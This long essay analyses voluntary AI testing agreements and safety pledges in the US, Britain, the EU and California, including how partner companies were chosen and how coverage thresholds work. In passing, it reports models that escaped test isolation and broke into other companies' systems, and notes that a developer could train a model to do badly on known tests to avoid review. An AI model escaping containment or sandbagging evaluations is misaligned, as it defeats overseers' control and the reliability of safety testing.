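# Voluntary agreements between governments and AI developers: choosing the partners and keeping obligations even

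## What governments and AI developers agree to, and why the choice of partner matters

On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, announced that it would test AI models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. The three companies had signed voluntary agreements, which companies can legally decline. Several governments now rely on such agreements to learn what frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) can do before the public gets them.

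According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may examine a company's models before and after release and do joint research with the company. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By that May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The three companies joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed in August 2024, bringing the total to five. CAISI has since renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. NIST did not explain in its announcement why it chose only these companies.

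CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and is the AI industry's main federal contact for testing commercial models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and later in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

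Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body founded in 2023. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. Its budget is roughly eight times CAISI's $10 million a year.

### Four kinds of instrument

People use "agreement" for documents that have little in common, and how much the choice of partner matters depends on the document.

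The May 2026 arrangement is a bilateral testing agreement, signed by one company and one testing body, that covers access to models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the 2024 US version, a separate memorandum of understanding with each company. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intended cooperation that normally creates no duty a court would enforce, so the government probably could not sue a company that stopped sending models. It is harder to be sure whether this is true of the renegotiated versions, because NIST published a press release about them but not the agreements themselves. CAISI can also make firmer agreements. NIST's list of CAISI news includes a research and development agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, which is a standard form of federal contract.

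The US government has also kept its wider scheme for testing frontier models secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November the administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

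A broad memorandum also has two signatories, but it covers safety work alongside investment, research or the use of the company's products in public services. Britain has signed and published several. These are also statements of intent and are not legally binding. Publication is an advantage over the American testing agreements because rivals can read what the favoured company promised. But combining these subjects obscures why the government signed. A minister who wants the company to open a new office and help the civil service has reasons to sign that are unrelated to how dangerous its models are, and outsiders cannot tell from the text which reasons led to the agreement.

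Companies can also sign a pledge together. On 29 September 2026, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and President Trump published the text the same day (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised internal controls on their models, outside audits and a board-level committee to check progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would go after misuse of AI. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving the public and so is the agency most likely to act on a broken public promise.

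The accord had no dates in it until December, when the companies agreed some with a White House task force. By the end of 2026 each is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor under contract and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. All of it remains voluntary, and nothing fixes when the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out. A company could sign up an auditor on 30 December and keep its word with no audit in sight. Still, the dates are public and identical for all six, so anyone can see in January who has missed one. (Stan lists SpaceX where the September reports list xAI.)

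A government can also set eligibility rules and publish a code that any eligible developer may sign, rather than picking partners as in the arrangements above. The main example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is optional, but the law behind the code binds developers whether they sign or not, and those that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. An open code leaves less room for favouritism, but some remains because someone still has to draft the code and define who is eligible, and large companies have more staff to send to the drafting meetings.

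### What a company gives and what it gets

Early access is the most obvious thing a company provides, and it is valuable. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and a leak about its capabilities would help competitors. Testers often want more than the version customers will see. According to NIST's May announcement, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A safeguard might be training that makes a model refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen. Testers can use the refusals to learn how well that safeguard holds up, but they need a version that answers to learn what the model knows, and therefore what a thief or a clever user might get out of it.

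A company would be especially unwilling to lose control of such a version, so providing it carries a security risk on top of the work of preparing it. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK AI Security Institute credited Anthropic and OpenAI with also providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Someone has to assemble and explain all this and answer questions, and the people who can do that are mostly the engineers trying to finish the model.

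Delay may be a greater burden on a developer than anything else it agrees to. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of US organisations and told everyone else that it was working with the US government to widen access. Anthropic's rivals release new models every few weeks, so foreign customers who have to wait may go elsewhere. A rival with no such arrangement would avoid that loss.

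In return, companies get technical help. According to NIST (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic both described in September 2025 concrete security improvements they had made after CAISI and UK AISI tested their systems. This is decent evidence, though it comes from the agencies and companies involved, which all want the arrangement to look useful. The benefit is still plausible, because government testers can bring knowledge of weapons and hostile states that a private company cannot lawfully acquire, and they are free to spend weeks attacking a product that its makers want to release.

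Signing an agreement gives a developer credibility. When Anthropic signed in 2024, its co-founder Jack Clark described the work as "setting new benchmarks for safe and trustworthy AI" in a statement to Alder, a reporter for FedScoop. A customer choosing between two models may well take government testing as a mark of quality, even though CAISI does not certify anything.

Influence over later rules is harder to document, since nobody writes it into an agreement, but there are signs of it. SC Magazine quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of the 2024 agreement, "we think it's important that this happens at the national level." A company that works with a national tester can use that relationship to argue against separate rules from fifty states. CAISI's remit is another sign. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*,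 the office tests models, helps industry develop voluntary standards and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The officials who get to know a company's engineers during a test therefore work in the same small office as those who help shape the standards, and may be the same people. Companies they already know probably have a head start in influencing those standards.

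The remaining benefit of an agreement is direct access to officials, which is most useful when a problem arises. A company that finds one of its models doing something alarming, or hears of a new export rule, can call an official it knows instead of writing to a general address, as a company without an agreement would.

### What the government gets and what it risks

Governments have few ways other than voluntary agreements to see a model before release. Testing lets officials learn what new capabilities to expect in hacking or in biological and chemical weapons, the risks on which CAISI concentrates, and gives them time to repair their own systems first. Stan reported that a senior US official gave Politico that reason for wanting to examine new models before allied governments do. Testing also trains government staff, who are unlikely to write sensible rules about frontier models if they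 have never worked with one.

The weakness of voluntary agreements is that a company can stop providing what it agreed to provide, as Britain found in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, and Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. UK AISI had eight times CAISI's funding, a good reputation and years of joint work with both companies, but it had no right to the model. Anthropic does not seem to have wanted the change itself, so a testing body can lose access because of a dispute between two governments, or merely because of one government's policy.

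A government also risks its independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff have had to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). Critics fear that CAISI's findings could be softened to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and money. The sources were anonymous, and an informal arrangement is difficult to prove or disprove, but CAISI is poorly placed to resist pressure because one director lasted days in April 2026, the next lasted a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly overstated, since NIST's news list shows new draft guidance and assessments of Chinese models. Congress was asking more narrowly about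 the public reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This may be a responsible company asking for a competent examiner. But CAISI regularly tests OpenAI, so the company is also helping to decide its examiner's budget, which should make people a little uneasy even if its motives are excellent.

### Favouritism and uneven obligations

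An office with $10 million a year cannot test every AI developer, so it has to choose which ones to work with. The chosen companies share secrets and may lose weeks of sales, but they gain help, standing and a direct contact in government. They could therefore complain about the burden, while companies left out could complain about missing the benefits.

Favouritism means giving a company a place, a benefit or easier terms for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the agreement. Obligations are uneven when developers whose models pose similar risks face different burdens. Giving a weak model a lighter test than a strong one is therefore not uneven, and giving both the same test might waste the testers' time.

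Suppose two developers, Larch and Rowan, have built models that are equally good at breaking into computer networks. The government tests both models for five weeks by the same method, but it gives only Larch a seat on the committee that drafts testing standards, because Larch has promised a data centre in the minister's home district. This is favouritism even though the two developers bear equal burdens.

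Suppose instead that there is no data centre deal, but the agency has staff for only one test at a time. It picks Larch because Larch's previous model did best on hacking tests, which is a legitimate reason. Larch waits five weeks, while Rowan releases an equally dangerous model at once and takes the customers. The obligation falls entirely on Larch, even though no official did anyone a favour. Making the agency publish its reasons would expose the data centre deal but wouldn't shorten the queue for testing. Hiring more testers would, though it wouldn't affect the deal.

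Real cases are rarely so clear, partly because the agreements cover overlapping but different sets of companies. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to have CAISI test its models, but it is not among the six companies that promised to hire an auditor by the end of December. Nvidia made that promise but was not among the five developers whose testing agreements CAISI had announced by May. One cannot call either gap an uneven obligation without knowing how the companies' models compare in risk, or call it favouritism without knowing whom the government invited, who declined, and why.

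## How governments have drawn up their lists of companies

Governments seldom publish which companies they invited to an agreement or which declined, but official announcements and a few reporters' work are enough to reconstruct roughly how several of the lists came about. Some began with private invitations, while officials compiled others by signing with whichever developer was ready or by advertising for members. In September 2026 the White House adopted a text that the head of one of the companies had drafted.

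### Private invitation

In May 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the White House invited the heads of Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to talk about the risks of AI. It did not invite Meta. An official told CNN that the meeting was for companies then leading the field, especially in consumer products.

By 21 July, Meta had joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI in voluntary commitments brokered by the Biden administration, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). The seven companies promised to have their models tested for security, partly by independent experts, and to set up ways of reporting vulnerabilities. They also promised to watermark AI-generated images and to publish flaws and risks, including effects on fairness and bias. The White House did not say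 who would audit these commitments.

Officials described the seven as leading AI companies and gave no other criterion. It's hard to derive the list from that description. Stability AI, in London, made one of the most widely used image generators in the world but wasn't included until the next round. Amazon was included from the start, although only selected customers could yet use its own Titan models, so officials may have used "leading" to mean large as much as advanced.

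The commitments did contain an eligibility threshold, which limited promises about particular models to models more powerful than any then released. The drafters named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of those already released. Officials therefore had a fair idea of which models worried them, but they used it to limit the duties rather than to choose the companies.

In September 2023 the administration added eight companies: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Many of their promises resembled the July ones, but their businesses were different. Nvidia mainly sold chips, Salesforce sold business software, and Scale AI prepared data on which other companies trained their models. The list now looked more like a group of well-known firms with some stake in AI than a group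 of frontier developers. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. Cohere, from Toronto, and Stability AI were the only foreign signatories. xAI, which Elon Musk had announced nine days before the July 2023 ceremony, never signed.

The Associated Press reported at the time that some experts and "upstart competitors" feared the regulation then under discussion could favor rich first movers, led by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because smaller companies might not be able to afford to comply. The pledges themselves cost little. But the White House presented them as a way of dealing with risks until Congress passed a law, so the companies that helped to word them had an early say in what a law might contain. The seven companies that signed in July had more of that say than the eight that signed much the same promises in September.

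The British and South Korean governments assembled an international list at the AI summit they co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later: Nvidia, the American coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

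The Seoul signatories took on more than the White House had asked for. Each was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set out in it the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it was not to develop or deploy the model at all. (Not all of them published in time.)

The two governments set no entry condition for Seoul either. Samsung is a major maker of phones and memory chips but was not an obvious frontier developer, and it may have helped that the summit was in its home country. Inflection signed two months after Microsoft had hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Alibaba was missing, although its models were already among China's best. So was DeepSeek, though few people outside China had heard of it in May 2024. A list of names goes out of date quickly in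 this industry and has to be revised. A rule based on what a model can do would have covered DeepSeek even if nobody had thought to include it.

Trump's officials also invited companies privately, with less publicity. On 4 August 2026 they called companies to the White House to go over a framework, ordered by the president in June, for reviewing models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia came. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft and "a variety of smaller companies", which it does not name. But one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be true if the smaller firms missed that discussion, but neither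 reporter says they did.

Nolan reported that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement. Smaller developers and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worried that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules. They could not check, because the administration published neither the framework nor a list of who had seen it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, complained that there was "no visibility into what firms, what organizations, or actors are participating" in shaping the framework. In August 2026 a company without an invitation could not read what the others had agreed to and then decide whether to ask for a place, as it could have in 2023.

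### Negotiation with whoever is ready

Testing agreements take longer to arrange than pledges because lawyers and engineers on both sides have to settle how a government office will handle an unreleased model. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had reasons to sign early. Anthropic had already let the British institute test a model that June, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported testing at the national level. NIST did not say whether it had approached other companies.

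For the next twenty months, the public list included only two companies. Google, Meta and xAI all released frontier models in that time without an announced agreement, though some may have informally shared models for examination. On the public record, two companies had accepted a duty that equally capable rivals had not, and this seems to be mostly because those two were willing.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST gave no reason for choosing them beyond calling them "leading U.S. AI labs" in the subheading of its announcement. "U.S." excludes Mistral and every Chinese developer, but "leading" is no more precise than it was in 2023 and does not obviously exclude Meta, Amazon or Nvidia, none of which NIST named.

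Meta's absence is the most puzzling. In August 2026 it became the third big developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. Nolan recounts that Irregular, an outside testing firm, had misconfigured the test, which let the model, Muse Spark 1.1, get onto the internet. The model then found and exploited a weakness in someone else's service. That ability makes it a natural candidate for CAISI's hacking tests. Meta may have declined to sign, been slow, or still be negotiating, or CAISI may have run out of staff. The public cannot tell which of these explains Meta's absence, and only one or two of them would be Meta's fault.

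It is also unclear whether the five companies agreed to the same terms. CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and may have brought them into line with the three newer ones. But NIST described the agreements as flexible, so even identical wording could require much more work from one company than from another.

Officials kept dealing with developers one at a time over the summer. According to Forlini, they worked with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. In June, officials had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, and only then worked with the company on the models' security, so Anthropic was in no position to say it wasn't ready.

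### An open call

NIST tried the opposite approach in November 2023, when it published a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, inviting organisations to join a consortium that would support its new AI Safety Institute. They could apply by sending a letter describing the expertise, data, models or products they would contribute. NIST would then offer those it accepted a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract it later used with OpenMined.

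In February 2024 the Commerce Department announced more than 200 members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, universities, civil-society groups, BP, Visa and Mastercard. NIST kept some control over selection because it had to accept each letter of interest. But it had published what it was looking for, so a rejected applicant would have had a basis for contesting the decision. Organisations that stayed out had mostly either chosen not to apply or missed the notice in the Federal Register. Missing such a notice is a real risk for a ten-person start-up and a greater one for a foreign developer.

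Members joined working groups that helped NIST write guidance on topics such as testing models, managing risk and labelling AI-generated content. The consortium could be so large because members did not have to hand over unreleased models, a requirement that would have made no sense for a company like BP. The same institute had more than 200 partners for writing guidance and, six months later, two for testing frontier models.

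NIST could have advertised for testing partners in the same way. Officials would still have had to choose among the applicants, but they would have known who wanted to take part and would have had to set their ranking criteria in advance.

### A text drafted by the industry

The week before six companies signed the accord of 29 September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at the White House state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The idea for the accord came out of their conversation, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*.

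Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, pieces together the rest from Gold's reporting and Politico's. Zuckerberg spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about principles to put to Trump. He sent a draft round before the executives' lunch at the White House on 29 September, and Huang gathered support for it among the guests. Five people familiar with the meeting gave Politico a similar account and described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Zuckerberg told reporters "the leaders" had drafted the principles. Meta declined to comment to Politico. All the other sources are anonymous, but there are several, they agree on the main points, and Zuckerberg's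 more modest version doesn't contradict them.

News reports have called the result a pact, a pledge and a deal. The single page that Trump posted on Truth Social, his social network, has the title White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It contains four commitments:

1. Each company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.
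2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of the internal team and the auditors and oversees the whole arrangement.

These are sensible measures for developers, and much of the industry was already taking them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, observed that the companies already had some of the measures in place in some form or had promised them before. The external auditor, for example, clearly builds on the independent testing of 2023. Such overlap is to be expected when companies write their own obligations, since they are unlikely to draft promises they know they will find hard to keep. Deutscher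 (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that existing controls also fail. OpenAI had disclosed the month before that a model had got past the mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet and had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who found such a weakness early would be useful even to a company that already thought its controls were good.

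The signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Rugaber and colleagues explained that xAI is now part of SpaceX, which is why later lists name SpaceX instead. Amodei, who had called for a slowdown in AI development, signed but said the same day that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

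Several people at the lunch represented companies that did not sign. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was there, and so was Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, according to Stan. Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, also attended. Neither Rugaber and colleagues nor Deutscher explained why these companies did not sign. It may matter that Bezos stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021. Nadella could certainly have signed for Microsoft, and the company was not avoiding government agreements in general, since it had a testing agreement with CAISI and had gone to the August meeting. Zuckerberg described the accord as one "that the whole industry could come to". Microsoft and Amazon may still sign, though they would be accepting a competitor's wording.

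In the week of 17 August, Trump telephoned Zuckerberg about a proposed national AI regulator, modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves. Zuckerberg raised objections but did not ask Trump to drop the plan. He argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relies on a Business Insider report and a single White House official. Six weeks later he was circulating an accord under which companies would monitor themselves and choose their own auditors. Someone who did not want a strong regulator would have had good reason to write such an accord. This doesn't show that Zuckerberg wrote it to head off the regulator, and the signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time.

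Deutscher reported that, according to the White House, representatives of the participating companies would also meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. A company outside the accord could later be judged by standards that its six competitors had written.

The government then used the list of signatories to decide which companies to invite. On 3 December its AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, met the six companies to agree the deadlines of 31 December and 31 January. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the same six companies and no others. Besides forming a safety team and hiring an auditor, each company is to draw up roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies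 on clock* (2026). At the same time, the task force and the six companies jointly gave an assurance that recent AI advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to current encryption. Speaking alongside the government on such a subject is a considerable privilege, and these companies had it because they had signed a one-page document about internal controls nine weeks earlier.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that future contact between the task force and the companies will go through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. This needs confirming, because Faisal writes for a small technology site and the larger outlets did not report it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. If the report is right, the arrangement will be awkward, because Microsoft and Amazon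 would belong to the channel for an accord they had not signed. Nvidia and xAI did sign but were not among those six members, so they would have to join, if they have not done so since, or rely on their competitors to pass on messages.

### Three American lists compared

The table lists the CAISI agreements announced by May 2026, the companies reporters have named as participants in the pre-release framework, and the signatories of the September accord.

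| Company | CAISI testing agreement | Pre-release framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Reported | Signed |
| Google | Yes | Reported | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Reported | Signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Reported | Did not sign |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes | Not named | Signed |
| Meta | None announced | Reported | Signed |
| Nvidia | None announced | Reported | Signed |
| Amazon | None announced | Not named | Did not sign |

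Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on all three lists. Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Nvidia are each on two, and no company is on only one. Amazon is on none, although it signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

The framework column is incomplete. Its names come from the two reports on the August meeting and a news article that the AI Now Institute reproduces. The article introduces the participants with the word "including", so it may not name them all. The smaller companies that Forlini mentions without naming also belong in the column. xAI may therefore be on all three lists, and Amazon may be on one.

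Even allowing for this, it's hard to think of one measure of risk that would produce all three columns. If officials had ranked developers by how dangerous their models were and set a cutoff, nearly the same companies should appear each time. Differences of purpose explain some of the variation. Nvidia is best known for the chips its fellow signatories use to train their models, and a company can have a board committee on AI safety without having a frontier model for CAISI to test. But the same reasoning would put Microsoft in the accord, since it is on both lists that concern testing, and it would put Meta among CAISI's partners.

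### What each route favours

Private invitation favours incumbents. Six of the seven companies on the 2026 lists had signed the White House commitments by September 2023, and the seventh, xAI, had only just started then and belongs to the richest man in the world. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because training a frontier model costs so much that the same few companies would probably dominate a fair list too. The mistakes officials made when using invitations are clearer evidence. They included Inflection after it had lost most of its staff and overlooked developers that were about to become important, and both errors favoured companies that officials had already heard of.

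When an agency signs with whichever developers are ready, early volunteers get the help, credibility and familiarity with officials that come with testing. They also bear the burdens alone until others join, and OpenAI and Anthropic waited twenty months for that. Meanwhile, a hesitant developer with a dangerous model can wait to see how the volunteers fare. If reluctant developers also tend to pose greater risks, which nobody has shown, this approach may most benefit the companies that a testing body most needs to reach.

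An industry draft favours companies with access to officials. Zuckerberg wrote the text that his competitors signed, even though his company had no announced testing agreement and had recently disclosed a break-in by one of its models. He had a seat beside the Speaker, a president who telephoned him and an ally in Huang. A small developer has no formal way to obtain these advantages. They were apparently not enough to bring in Microsoft, so access to officials helps a company to write the terms but does not guarantee that the industry will accept them.

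The open call was the only route that gave companies without government contacts a reasonable chance of joining. It produced a broad membership but light obligations, probably in part because an obligation that suits both OpenAI and Visa cannot be very demanding. It was also slow. NIST took three months to go from its notice to a list of members, while the accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week. The administration was under pressure after a summer of hacking incidents, and midterm elections were five weeks away, so it was always likely to prefer the quicker method, which mostly limited it to people it already knew.

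## Criteria for deciding which developers and models are covered

A government can write a rule and let developers work out whether it covers them, instead of choosing companies by name. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department should aim for definitions that accurately identify frontier models, are simple, can be verified by outsiders, and can be applied by a developer before it trains or releases a model. These aims conflict because the facts that are easiest to check early are often poor indicators of how dangerous a model is.

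### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures the work put into training rather than the model's capabilities, but more compute has generally produced more capable models. Reaching the legal thresholds costs so much that nobody does it by accident. Developers can also estimate compute in advance. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (5×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 6×10^25 operations.

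Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows that the amendments of that month did not change the figure. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A model between the two thresholds would therefore be covered by the EU's but not by California's.

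The lower threshold already covers many models. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025, while only a handful had passed 10^26, California's threshold. Epoch projects that 357 models will have passed 10^25 by 2030 and 239 will have passed 10^26, so California's threshold will also cover many models before long.

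The Commission can change its threshold without a new law. France and Germany pushed it to raise the figure to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold may well be too low, but officials who choose a new number will have a good idea which companies it exempts, so a numerical rule still leaves room for favouritism.

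The California Department of Technology cannot change the state's figure. It took comments until 1 June 2026 and must send its recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that developers can plan their training to stay below a compute threshold, that better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and that training after the main run can change a model's capabilities while using little compute. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. However, it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that downloads another developer's open model and uses a thousandth of the original compute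 to teach it to hack would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, even though it, not the original developer, gave the model that skill.

Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but SB 53 has no such provision, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A compute threshold therefore burdens developers who train inefficiently more than those who train efficiently.

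### Measured capability

Officials mostly worry about what a model can do, so it makes sense to test that directly. But a developer can't know a model's score until the model exists, and perhaps not until it has finished the later stages of training. By then the developer has spent the money and may have promised customers a release date.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the test. For the mathematics questions in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the model's Beijing developer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test that gives a model vulnerable versions of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how powerful an attack it can build. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 24% for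 the same model on the same benchmark. A difference in setup probably explains the gap. The gap hardly matters in a research report, but if the threshold for government review were 23%, it would decide whether a company had to wait a month.

The main attraction of a capability test is that it puts the burden on whoever makes the dangerous model, including a small company that has never dealt with a government. However, small companies will find it harder to run the evaluations. A developer can also avoid review by training a model to do badly on known tests, or by submitting a weak version and improving it afterwards.

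The EU combines the two approaches. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Sexton favours this flexibility and notes that California and New York have no explicit equivalent.

### Revenue and users

Under SB 53, a frontier developer's obligations depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

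New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. An amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) explains. The new definition will exclude start-ups that spend heavily on compute but have little revenue, which the original would have included.

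Revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply. A developer can find the figure in last year's accounts, and an auditor can check it. Because SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue, a rich company can't avoid the test by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But an affiliate has to control the developer, or be under common control with it, so a large minority investor's revenue doesn't count.

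Z.ai shows that revenue can be a poor measure of a developer's importance. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. The company's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling, it will pass $500 million in 2028, and Z.ai will become a large developer under SB 53 in 2029, assuming its models also pass the compute threshold. Its market value was already $65 billion in July 2026.

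The number of users measures how many people a faulty model could affect. The EU uses it as one of several factors in designation, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A developer learns the number only after release, too late to decide whether to test the model beforehand, and companies that publish their weights may not know it even then. The measure would also rank a popular but weak chatbot above a highly capable hacking model with a dozen customers, even though those customers could do a lot of harm.

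### Country, open weights and willingness

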